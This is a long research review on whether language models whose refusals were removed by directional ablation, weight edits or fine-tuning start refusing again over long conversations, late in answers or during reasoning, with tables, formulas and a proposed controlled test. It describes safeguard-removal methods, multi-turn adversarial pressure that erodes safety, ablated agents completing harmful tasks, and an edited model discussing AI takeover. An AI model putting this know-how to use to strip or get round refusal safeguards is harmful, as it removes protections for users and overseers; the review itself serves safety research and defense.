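Models stripped of refusal show little sign of refusing again during a conversation, but hardly anyone has looked. The evidence consists of 30 short dialogues from 2023, two studies of models that carry out tasks with software tools, an experiment in which an edited model talked to itself, and some measurements of refusal within single long answers. In none of this work did a model receive the same harmful request both at the start of a conversation and late in it. Developers don't appear to have published such a test of their helpful-only models either.

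### Follow-up questions in 2023

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmful single-message examples, then checked whether the models stayed unsafe beyond the first reply. Two annotators asked the models 30 questions from outside the training data and continued each dialogue for up to four turns, the most the context limit allowed. The first answer was unsafe in all 30 dialogues, and the second in 28. Yang and colleagues report slightly fewer unsafe answers at the third and fourth turns.

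The paper doesn't specify whether the two lapses were refusals, harmless answers or muddled replies. Two is slightly more than chance would suggest. On single questions, the fine-tuned models gave violating answers 98.0% to 99.5% of the time. If follow-up questions were no different, the probability of two or more lapses in 30 would be about 1% to 12%. But the follow-ups were new questions and may have been milder than the opening ones. There was also no unmodified model for comparison, so the effect of the conversation itself is unknown.

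This was an easy test of whether removal lasts. Every dialogue began with an unsafe answer, which stayed in the context and may have made another more likely. A harmful request made after three turns of harmless conversation could get a different response.

### Agents that work through harmful tasks

An agent is a model that acts through software. The model requests an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses its next step. A long run therefore resembles a long conversation in which a program mostly takes the user's place.

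*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) tested two Llama 3.1 models, each with and without its refusal direction, on 28 harmful tasks that involved deception, manipulation or other illegal activity.

| Model | Completed | Refused | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, unmodified | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| 70B, ablated | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| 8B, unmodified | 18 | 3 | 7 |
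| 8B, ablated | 26 | 0 | 2 |

After the ablation, the 70B model's refusals and other failures fell from a combined 10 to 2, and none of its runs ended in a refusal. The 8B model completed eight more tasks after the ablation, although it had refused only three before. Greater ability probably doesn't explain the extra completions beyond those three, because both models did slightly worse on 24 harmless tasks after the ablation. Some of the earlier failures may have been half-hearted attempts that the scoring did not count as refusals. The 8B figures are also uncertain, because a chart caption in the paper describes the unmodified model as refusing most of the harmful tasks.

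Lermen and colleagues scored only the final output, so a model that objected halfway through and then carried on would count as having completed the task. For some tasks, the only evidence of success was the model's own report. The result shows that refusal did not stop the ablated agents, but they may still have objected along the way.

Agents are also a poor guide to ordinary dialogue, because models refuse less when they have tools. When Lermen and colleagues asked the unmodified models about the same 28 tasks in a plain chat, the models refused every time. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues measured this gap on matched requests. Llama 3.1 70B refused 89.2% of them in conversation but 60.7% when it had tools and an instruction to use them. For the 8B model, the rate dropped from 94.1% to 9.6%.

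Refusals in conversation may also be harder to remove. Rodríguez and colleagues gradually weakened a model's refusal direction and tested it on requests it had refused both with and without tools. The refusals with tools disappeared first. They treat this as suggestive, because the intervention may not have affected both settings equally. Still, an ablation strong enough to eliminate an agent's refusals might leave some in a chat.

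### A newer agent test without refusals

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four unmodified models with published versions edited to refuse less. The agents examined small programs with planted flaws in a closed environment, so the work was legitimate. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model completed its task, for both this security work and a set of ordinary coding tasks.

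| Model | Security, unmodified | Security, edited | Coding, unmodified | Coding, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The unmodified Gemma models never refused in the security tests, so fewer refusals cannot explain why the edited versions did better. The edited versions did better because they more often named the right part of the program and gave evidence for the flaw. They had a similar advantage in ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse. The edited Llama completed no tasks, mainly because it could not use the tools properly. This was the recorded failure in 124 of its 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the unmodified model. Someone who counted only completed tasks could mistake this failure for restored safety.

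The two edited Gemma models did not refuse at any point in their 300 security runs, each of which could take many steps. But the unmodified models did not refuse this work either, so the test can't show whether the edit would hold against requests that normally trigger refusals.

### An edited model in conversation with itself

In another experiment, two copies of Gemma 4 31B talked to each other for up to 50 turns, as did two copies of a published version whose refusals had been removed. The publisher had used the same kind of broad weight edit that eliminated nearly all of this model's refusals in Young's tests. Each copy received the other's messages as user messages. Only the first copy saw the opening prompt, which ranged from an invitation to do whatever it liked to an explicit invitation to scheme, deceive or harm.

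After the neutral invitation, both versions tended to end up in similar loops of blissful farewells. A simple classifier based on word and phrase frequencies could still tell the two versions apart with about 80% accuracy, so the edit had changed how the model wrote even when there was nothing to refuse.

After the explicit invitation to harm, the unmodified model quickly raised safety concerns, while the edited model discussed at length how AI could take control from humans. An automatic safety classifier flagged messages mostly in conversations with this opening, but a manual review found nothing particularly disturbing among them.

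The account of the experiment doesn't describe any refusals, warnings or moral objections reappearing in the edited model's later messages, but it also doesn't count them turn by turn, so an occasional objection could have gone unreported. The setup also made objections less likely, because each copy was responding to a partner that had already embraced the theme, and no user made a new harmful request late in the conversation. Speculation about an AI takeover is also a milder test than a practical request for help with a crime. At most, the experiment suggests that an edited model can pursue a harmful theme for dozens of turns without its objections obviously returning.

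### Refusals late in a single answer

The most direct evidence of refusal returning comes from single answers, in which a model can begin to help and then change course. *Autoresearch*, a blog post from September 2026, describes this in two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The author suppressed their refusal direction while the models ran. When replies were allowed to be longer, GLM-5.3-Flash went from answering 21 out of 32 harmful requests to answering 16, and the larger GLM-5.3 went from 12 to 6.

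According to the post, the models answer helpfully for a paragraph before their safety training takes effect again. Another developer's version of GLM-5.3-Flash, with permanently edited weights, showed a similar drop, from 28 to 19. A DeepSeek model dropped only from 26 to 24, so the effect may depend on the model.

The author checked the longer GLM replies by hand, and this stricter scoring could account for part of the fall. The samples are also small. If the effect is real, tests that examine only the start of a reply will overstate how much refusal was removed. Young compared one such test, which looks for refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens, with an AI judge. The phrase count did not underestimate refusals on average, although the two methods differed by a mean of 7 percentage points per model. Late refusals are therefore less likely to be common in all edited models, but they could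 still occur in the GLM family.

### What users have noticed

The few user reports that bear on this question are anecdotes, and most have other explanations. In *the abliteration doesn't work*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user complains that a 32-billion-parameter abliterated model concluded partway through its reasoning that it should refuse. The user later blamed quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, because the problem disappeared with a different quantized copy.

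McUH, in *Good model for its size but can engage guardrails*, reports that a community role-play model never refused within a story. When McUH stepped outside the story and asked for a description for an image, the model moralized and sometimes refused. The change in the kind of request, rather than the length of the chat, seems to have caused this. The post doesn't establish whether anyone had removed the model's refusals.

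Long inputs can break an edited model. In *Broken on long context*, kurnevsky reports that an abliterated Llama produced garbage when given about 33,000 characters, while the unmodified model did not. None of these users describes a model that answered a request early in a chat and refused the same request many turns later.

### What a controlled test would need

A proper test would send the same harmful requests at turn 1 and turn 20, without tools, to both the edited model and the unmodified original. The original is needed because a conversation can change how often any model refuses. The normalized effect, which is the share of the original's refusals that the edit eliminates, can be compared across turns as well as languages.

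In one invented example, the original model refuses 50% of the requests at turn 1 and 95% at turn 20, while the edited model refuses 5% and 9.5%. The edited model's refusals nearly double, but the normalized effect is 0.90 at both turns. The removal works as well as before, and both models refuse more as the conversation goes on. In a second invented example, the original refuses 90% and then 60%, and the edited model 5% and then 15%. The normalized effect falls from 0.94 to 0.75, so the removal works less well late in the conversation.

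Both models would also need identical earlier turns, including the replies. Otherwise, the original would reach turn 20 with its own refusals in the context, and the edited model would not. This difference could matter a great deal. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), attacks on unmodified models succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.64% of those that began with a refusal, though some of that gap may reflect harder requests.

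*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) studied a different problem, whether a model would decline to answer unanswerable questions. It kept the final question fixed and varied the length of the conversation from one to nine turns. The model was more likely to attempt the unanswerable question after earlier questions that had answers, but not after earlier unanswerable ones. A test of whether refusals return would similarly need separate histories of harmless conversation, answered harmful requests and refused harmful requests.

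Experiments should control for context length, since a request at turn 20 follows much more text than one at turn 1. Researchers could place the same amount of unrelated text before the request in a single message. If refusals also rise there, length is a likelier cause than the exchange of turns. The conversation history must also stay in the context. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested unmodified models over 20 turns but gave them at most their four most recent replies, so a model at turn 20 saw no more of its earlier replies than at turn 5.

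Judges would have to read whole replies and count refusals, warnings, harmless substitutes and broken text separately. Testing harmless requests at turn 20 would show whether the edited model still works in a conversation that long. Both models should run at the same numerical precision to rule out quantization as the cause of any difference.

If researchers later add tools, they should score actions separately from words, as *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did with unmodified models. One of the models tested, Command R 7B, called tools on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its rate of unsafe calls was low because it seldom used tools, not because it showed good judgment about when to use them.

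Thirty dialogues would be too few for such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 140 requests at each turn if they used different requests at the two turns. Using the same requests at both turns could reduce that number, but they would still need to sample each reply several times to separate a real change from chance. They would also have to repeat the test in other languages, because no existing conversation test examines whether a removal that holds over many turns in English also does so in Korean or Yoruba.

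## How does a conversation raise or lower a model's tendency to refuse?

A long conversation can make an unmodified model refuse more or less often, and its content seems to matter more than its length. Models playing a character refuse harmful requests more often as a harmless dialogue goes on, but models give more and more unsafe replies when the user keeps pursuing the same harmful aim. The studies that found these effects used models with refusal intact, so applying the findings to edited models is a prediction.

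### Role-play that wears off

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) sent seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same requests early and late in a conversation. Research on edited models lacks this comparison. A system prompt told each model to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat. Each 102-turn dialogue was either an interview with the character or a series of ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans.

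The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from an empty history to the full conversation, and added every test request at each point. The test contained 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as "How do I kill a python script?" An AI judge decided whether each reply was a refusal and agreed with a human on 49 of 50 sampled replies.

At the start of a dialogue, models playing a character refused fewer unsafe requests than the same models without one. They refused more at every later point than they had at the start, and in long dialogues they refused at least as many as the models without a character. Refusals rose less in larger models. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about causing someone pain at first but declined it after 102 turns.

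Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the change to the model drifting from the character back to its default behaviour. Other measurements support this. The models' answers fitted the character less well as the dialogue went on, and by the end the number of word patterns that distinguished them from default answers had fallen by 41%. Even the longest dialogues were well within the models' context limits, so the description of the character was still in the context. The researchers suggest that its influence weakens as the conversation grows.

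Fading doesn't fully explain the rise in refusals. The characters faded faster during ordinary tasks than during interviews, but in long dialogues the models refused more unsafe requests after interviews. Interviews also made them refuse more safe requests, so part of that rise was a general reluctance to answer. After ordinary tasks, the models refused more unsafe requests than at the start but fewer safe ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

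A simple formula shows what fading would do in an edited model. Let b be the model's refusal rate without a character, p₀ its rate when it first takes on the character, and w the share of the character's influence that is left:

refusal rate = b − w(b − p₀)

As the character fades, w falls from 1 to 0 and the refusal rate moves from p₀ to b. With invented rates of p₀ = 75% and b = 95%, an intact model's refusals rise by 20 points. If an edited model has p₀ = 3% and b = 5%, its refusals rise by only 2 points, because fading would return it to its own default, which is to answer.

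The prediction is different if a role or an instruction suppressed the refusals and the weights are unchanged. The model still refuses by default, so a long conversation could bring most of its refusals back. Someone who didn't know how the refusals had been suppressed could mistake this for a failed edit. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test edited models, so the prediction for those models is untested.

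### What an early refusal changes

A model's own earlier replies are also part of the text it reads. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* covered six models and seven languages, with five turns per conversation. Attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.64% of those that began with a refusal. The paper attributes this gap to the refusal staying in the context and making a harmful reply less likely later. The gap could also come from how the study counts harmful conversations, or from differences between the requests.

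A conversation counts as harmful if any of its replies was harmful, including the first. In 30.5% of conversations the first reply was already harmful, which raises the overall average but can't affect the group that began with a refusal. The paper doesn't give a rate for conversations whose first reply was neither harmful nor a refusal, but its other figures imply one:

| First reply | Share of conversations (%) | Harmful within five turns (%) |
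|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30.5 | 100 (by definition) |
| Refusal | 29.0 | 6.6 |
| Neither | 40.5 | about 55 |

The last figure is (54.7 − 30.5 − 1.9) / 40.5, where 1.9 is the contribution of conversations that began with a refusal. It is approximate because the published rates are averages over models and sets of requests. The gap between 55% and 6.6% is too large for the counting method to explain. Differences between models don't explain it either, since the same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B alone gives about 49% and 8.2%.

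Selection is harder to rule out. At the first turn, a model is most likely to refuse the most blatant requests, and it might refuse those at any later turn too, whatever it had said before. Of the study's four sets of opening requests, the one from a public benchmark had refusals in 49.2% of first replies, and 45.4% of its conversations became harmful. In the set that people wrote for the study, the figures were 11.6% and 60.8%. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would first refusals that make the rest of the conversation less likely to become harmful.

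The benchmark requests don't seem to have been harder in general. If 6.6% of conversations became harmful after a refusal in both sets, then about 67% of the benchmark conversations with a neutral first reply became harmful, compared with 49% in the other set. This estimate is rough and doesn't account for differences between requests within a set, so how much of the gap is due to selection is unknown. Researchers could measure this by sending the same request many times and comparing the conversations in which the model refused at first with those in which it didn't.

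Once a model had refused, it was almost as unlikely to give a harmful reply later in Japanese as in English. Over all conversations, 40.9% became harmful in English and 71.1% in Japanese, but after an initial refusal the rates were 3.8% and 5.7%. Selection could contribute here too, if models refuse only the most blatant requests in Japanese.

An early refusal has much less effect when later messages change what the request appears to be for. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that looked harmful but had a legitimate purpose, which simulated users explained in later turns. The researchers grouped the conversations by whether the first reply had provided none, some or most of the legitimate information. All three groups ended with similar harmfulness scores, between 3.0 and 3.3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

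The safety of the first reply still partly predicted the safety of the whole conversation. In a statistical model of the same data, a first reply that scored one point higher on safety was associated with a conversation score 0.56 points higher. Part of this link is automatic, because the conversation's score is that of its most harmful reply, which can be the first. In the multilingual study, by contrast, the attacker kept returning to the harmful topic, so the original reason for refusing remained.

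If refusals do make further refusals more likely, an edited model could refuse more often as a conversation goes on, even though nothing inside it has recovered. Let p be the chance that it refuses after answering the previous request, and q the chance that it refuses after refusing the previous one. Over a long conversation, the refusal rate approaches

p / (1 − q + p)

Suppose the model refuses 5% of requests at the first turn. At later turns, it refuses 5% of the time if it complied at the previous turn (p = 0.05) and 80% of the time if it refused (q = 0.8). The refusal rate is then 8.75% at the second turn and approaches 20% as the conversation continues. The refusals would be concentrated in a few conversations, in runs that each start with a chance refusal. If the edit also weakened the model's response to its own refusals, so that q is only 0.1, the rate would stay at about 5%.

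This prediction is also untested. Yang and colleagues held 30 dialogues with fine-tuned models, but all 30 began with an unsafe answer, so they can't show what happens after a chance refusal.

### Conversations that keep pursuing one harmful aim

Persistent pressure from a user can reduce a model's safety well beyond the first few turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested this on three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who pursued a fixed harmful aim, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 rated every reply as safe or unsafe. Each conversation began with one of two requests, about either specialized medical advice or weapons. The table gives the percentage of safe replies at three points in the conversation.

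| Model and topic | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Each rate describes the replies at one point in the conversation, so unlike a count of conversations without any harmful reply, it doesn't automatically fall as the conversation grows. For the shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives for every message on both sides and scored all the branches. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and topic. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but two opening requests are too few to show how common it is.

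The classifier measured safety rather than refusal, and it counts a harmless answer as safe, so the refusal rate may have changed differently. The measured rates also depend on the judge. When the multilingual study replaced its usual judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of this classifier, the average rate of harmful conversations dropped to 11.2%, but the differences between languages kept the same general pattern.

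Llama Guard generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the assistant's replies became less safe, so more explicit messages don't explain the decline. The user can still pursue the harmful aim indirectly through messages rated safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions remain in the context and make further ones more likely. They don't attribute the decline to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all changed together.

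In the role-play study, unsafe requests drew more refusals after 102 harmless turns. Here, safety declined after about half as many turns with a persistent harmful aim. The studies used different models and measures, but their results make it unlikely that more turns always change refusal rates in the same direction.

Persistent pressure should make an edited model refuse less often as a conversation continues. The model would already answer most harmful requests, and its answers would build up in the context and make refusals rarer still. This could cancel out the effect of an occasional early refusal, depending on whether the history contains mostly answers or mostly refusals. Salmani and Lewis did not include edited models, so this prediction is also untested.

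### The refusal signal inside the model

A change in behaviour doesn't show what changed inside the model. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever its internal state extends more than 5 units along the refusal direction. A conversation could make it refuse less by reducing that distance from 7 units to 4, or by raising the threshold from 5 to 8. Both changes would produce the same replies, but they have different implications for a model whose refusal direction has been removed.

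Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, measured a refusal-related signal before and after adding a turn. They derived a direction at each layer by comparing harmful requests that the model had refused with harmful requests that it had answered. The signal for a request x is the average cosine similarity, over all L layers, between the model's state h at the last token and that layer's direction v:

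s(x) = (1/L) × the sum over all layers of cos(h(x), v)

The signal counts as active when s is above zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was active on 93.0% of 200 harmful requests sent alone. This fell to 89.5% when the requests came after a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply.

The difference is only seven requests, so a single harmless turn hardly affected the signal. However, Kwon and colleagues counted how often the signal was above zero in each setting, which could hide a drop in strength. A request whose signal fell from 0.10 to 0.02 would still count as active. One earlier turn is also much shorter than the dialogues in which refusal rates changed.

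Other text can change the signal much more. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters three versions of each harmful claim, which stated it, questioned it, or questioned and then reaffirmed it. Across 108 sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the reaffirmed versions. Reaffirming the claim restored 12 of the 23 refusals lost to questioning it.

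The internal signal recovered to a similar extent. Questioning the claim weakened the signal along the refusal direction in 99 of another 105 samples, and reaffirming the claim reversed 63% of the drop. In the invented model with a threshold of 5, a signal that starts at 8 units and drops to 4 would return to about 6.5, and the model would refuse again. A signal that starts at 6 and drops to 3 would return only to about 4.9, and the model would answer.

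Xu and colleagues also tested whether the missing part of the signal mattered. They took 13 cases in which the model had refused the direct statement but not the reaffirmed version. When they changed the model's internal state on the reaffirmed version to match its state on the direct statement, it refused in 12. A narrower change restored 11 refusals, but only 1 after the researchers removed the part of that change along the refusal direction. The effect depended heavily on this direction, at least in these selected cases.

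The experiment apparently placed all the text in a single message, so it isn't direct evidence about conversations. But it shows that a model's refusal signal can stay weakened after later text restores the harmful meaning. If the same happens across turns, an intact model could refuse a request at the start of a conversation and answer an equivalent one later, despite understanding it.

The setting can also change how strong a harm signal a model needs before it refuses. Rodríguez and colleagues found that this threshold was higher when models had tools, although information about harm remained readable in their internal states. Making the relevant tools visible was enough to lower refusal rates in all eight models, even when the instructions asked for an answer in ordinary prose. They did not test whether additional turns can shift the threshold in the same way.

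Directional ablation sets the signal along the deleted direction to zero, whatever the conversation contains, so harmless turns, questions and reaffirmations should not be able to restore refusals through that direction. A lower refusal threshold could restore them only if it fell below zero, and the model would then also refuse harmless requests, whose signal is zero too. If an ablated model began to refuse only harmful requests late in a conversation, a signal outside the deleted direction would have to be the cause.

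A fine-tuned model could behave differently, because fine-tuning doesn't necessarily delete the direction. If a typical harmful request still produced a signal of 4 units, just below the threshold for refusal, a conversation that added 2 units would bring the refusal back. Both predictions are untested, because Kwon, Xu, Rodríguez and their colleagues did not measure how these signals change over a conversation in a model whose refusals have been removed.

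## Why can some refusal survive when its main direction is deleted?

Some refusals survive because models refuse requests for different reasons, and a direction computed from harmful requests captures some of those reasons poorly. A refusal can also turn into an evasive answer or return while the model reasons. There is less evidence that models rebuild refusal after losing the direction.

### Different kinds of refusal

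*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts requests that a model might decline into 11 kinds. Six concern safety or content policy. The others include requests that lack necessary information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction by comparing declined requests with harmless ones that the model answered.

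In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise doesn't explain this range, because directions recomputed from small random samples of harmful requests had an average similarity of 0.96 to a reference direction.

They then ablated one direction, derived from safety requests, and tested Gemma on 47 requests of each kind, all of which it had refused before the ablation. The similarities in the table are measured against the study's general safety direction, which apparently differs from the ablated one.

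| Kind of request | Similarity to the general safety direction | Still refused after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 11 |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0 |
| Safety, from a second benchmark | 0.66 | 15 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0 |
| Requests that sound dangerous | 0.63 | 4 |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 0.31 | 45 |
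| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45 |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 0.23 | 45 |
| Requests with missing information | 0.13 | 34 |

Most of the surviving refusals had little to do with safety. Some may not be refusals in the ordinary sense, because the study's automatic judge also counted replies that asked for clarification or admitted a limitation before offering partial help. Human annotators disagreed about many of those replies.

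In tests in low-resource languages, a model can refuse harmless requests because it understands them poorly, as Aziz and colleagues' Yoruba results suggest. These refusals could survive even if an edit removed every safety refusal.

After the same kind of ablation, Llama-3-8B also still declined 43% of the requests from the second safety benchmark. The researchers chose these requests because Gemma refused them, so the table's "before" rate of 100% doesn't apply to Llama. But unless the ablation created new refusals, at least 43% of Llama's original refusals survived.

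The different kinds of refusal also have a lot in common. The direction for requests with missing information has a similarity of only 0.13 to the main direction, so by the simplified formula 1 − c², deleting the main direction would leave 98% of it, yet two thirds of those refusals disappeared. Adding any of the 11 directions to a model's internal states made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. Nearly 90% of the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features most strongly associated with each kind of refusal were the same for all 11 kinds. Most of the comparisons used the same harmless requests, which may account for part of this overlap.

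Refusals can also survive because the researchers estimated the direction badly, as probably happened in Bashkir and Tajik. In another test on Gemma, they ablated each of the 11 directions separately, and no single ablation turned more than 14.1% of the model's refusals into answers.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) adds evidence that some models store refusal redundantly. In four models, steering about a third of the components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of steering all of them. The remaining components still produced 17.8% of the full effect in a Mistral model and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. These experiments strengthened refusal instead of deleting it, so they don't show that the remaining components alone would keep a model refusing.

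### Deflection instead of refusal

A model can stop refusing openly and still not answer. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B using questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. They suppressed features associated with such questions and had an AI judge sort the replies into formal refusals, deflections, and other replies.

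| Reply | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65 | 40 |
| Deflection | 35 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

After the intervention, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 35% according to a separate classifier based on typical refusal wording, but the model revealed hardly more than before. Its average compliance rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the confidence interval included zero.

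The test used at most 20 questions, none of them harmful, so it can't show how often deflection replaces a safety refusal. There is a hint in a separate experiment from the study, where Khindkar and Povarova suppressed harm-related features late in the network and some replies changed from saying the model could not help to warning that the request was dangerous. The body-positive campaign that the ablated Gemma proposed in Korean may be another case of harmlessness surviving in a different form.

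The direction associated with harmful requests also affects how a model words its refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova added it while asking Gemma questions about itself, the model still declined to answer most of them, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions at the same strength gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. Deleting such a direction could therefore remove familiar refusal phrases without removing the tendency to decline.

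### Refusals reached through reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, which gives them more opportunities to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied when four open models decide whether to refuse. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer.

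In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model would refuse. Once the chain of thought was fixed, the average standard deviation of the scores was only 0.003. If a model had already decided before reasoning, fixing the chain would make little difference to the standard deviation. Suppose instead that one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 over all the answers, but 0 among answers from the same chain. The real models showed a milder version of this pattern.

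On requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning, the first sentence of that reasoning often determined whether a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 would refuse. The outcome took shape more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the end of the request and one from the chain of thought, and ablated each separately. The table shows the percentage of 487 test requests that they counted as refusals, meaning the average score was below 0.4.

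| Model | Before | After, direction from the request | After, direction from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Most refusals disappeared, even in GPT-OSS-20B. But on 24 requests that all four models had always refused, GPT-OSS-20B's average score rose to only 0.56 with the direction from the request and 0.52 with the direction from the reasoning.

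These two averages are similar for different reasons. With the direction from the request, the low average mostly reflects damage to the model. About 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts never reached a complete answer, often because the reasoning went in circles or became gibberish, and these attempts scored 0. The completed answers must therefore have averaged about 0.93 (0.56 / 0.60). With the direction from the reasoning, only 4.1% of attempts were incomplete, so the completed answers averaged about 0.54, and the low average reflects refusals or weak answers.

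In printed examples, the ablated models' reasoning could still describe a request as illegal or harmful before the models answered it. Such reasoning could lead to a refusal in another attempt, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test whether the surviving refusals arose this way. The directions from the request and the reasoning generally had low cosine similarity, so a decision made during reasoning may also depend on a direction that the ablation missed.

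Ablation also reduced these models' general ability more than it did in the older chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, compared with an average of less than 1% on general benchmarks in the older models. The refusal direction in reasoning models therefore seems to overlap with information that they use for other tasks.

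### Does the model repair itself?

Self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for the loss of an earlier one, can be partial. If a component adds 2 units to the score of the correct next word, but deleting it lowers that score by only 0.5, the later parts have made up the other 1.5.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this effect for many attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier text. The repair was incomplete, so deleting a head still changed the output slightly. *The Hydra Effect* reports compensation even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Practice at working with missing parts therefore can't be the only cause.

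None of this work was about refusal. The closest evidence comes from Prakash and colleagues, who found features that were inactive on a harmful request but seemed to matter once the researchers suppressed other features. In further tests on Llama-3.1-8B, about 74% of these redundant features became active after the suppression. Amplifying the corresponding features in Gemma-2-2B made it describe meditation as potentially harmful, and amplifying them more strongly made it refuse to discuss meditation. In the same test, Llama produced only a stray "no".

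This is good evidence that parts of Gemma's refusal mechanism can take over from each other. But the researchers suppressed individual features rather than deleting the single refusal direction, so it doesn't show that refusal recovers when that direction is deleted.

Apparent self-repair can also result from the way researchers delete a signal. Ahmad and colleagues make this argument in a paper from October 2026. They point out that setting a component to zero doesn't necessarily make its signal neutral. The strength of the signal after an intervention is

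λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the value that the researcher sets, m is the midpoint between the component's values in two opposite cases, and Δ is its value in the opposite case minus its value in the current one. As before, λ is 1 for an intact signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a reversed one.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of directional ablation, in which harmful requests averaged 6.2 units along the refusal direction and harmless ones 1.2. The midpoint is 3.7 and Δ is −5. Ablation sets the value to 0, so λ = 2 × 3.7 / (−5), or about −1.5. On this measure, ablation moves the state past that of a typical harmless request. A later component that normally counteracts the refusal signal would then push towards refusal, even without a backup switching on.

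Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on true-or-false judgements and on a grammatical task in GPT-2, an early language model. In GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the predicted pattern, and all seven had already been counteracting the signal. They leave open whether the result holds for tasks in which a model writes longer text.

Their account also doesn't easily fit Prakash and colleagues' features, which were inactive before the suppression, because a component that is already counteracting a signal should be active in the intact model. But a sparse autoencoder shows a feature as inactive until it passes a threshold, so weaker activity could go unnoticed. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by weakening the refusal direction in small steps. A backup should become active only after the signal falls below some level, whereas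 a component that was already counteracting the signal should change steadily from the start.

### Longer refusals and refusals that come later

Training can also affect how well refusal survives. Most chat models refuse in a short, formulaic opening sentence. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this makes refusal easy to isolate. They trained three models to give a neutral overview of the topic first, then refuse and explain the ethical reasons. The table shows refusal scores in percent before and after deleting the refusal direction, which the researchers recomputed for each trained model.

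| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after | Extended refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

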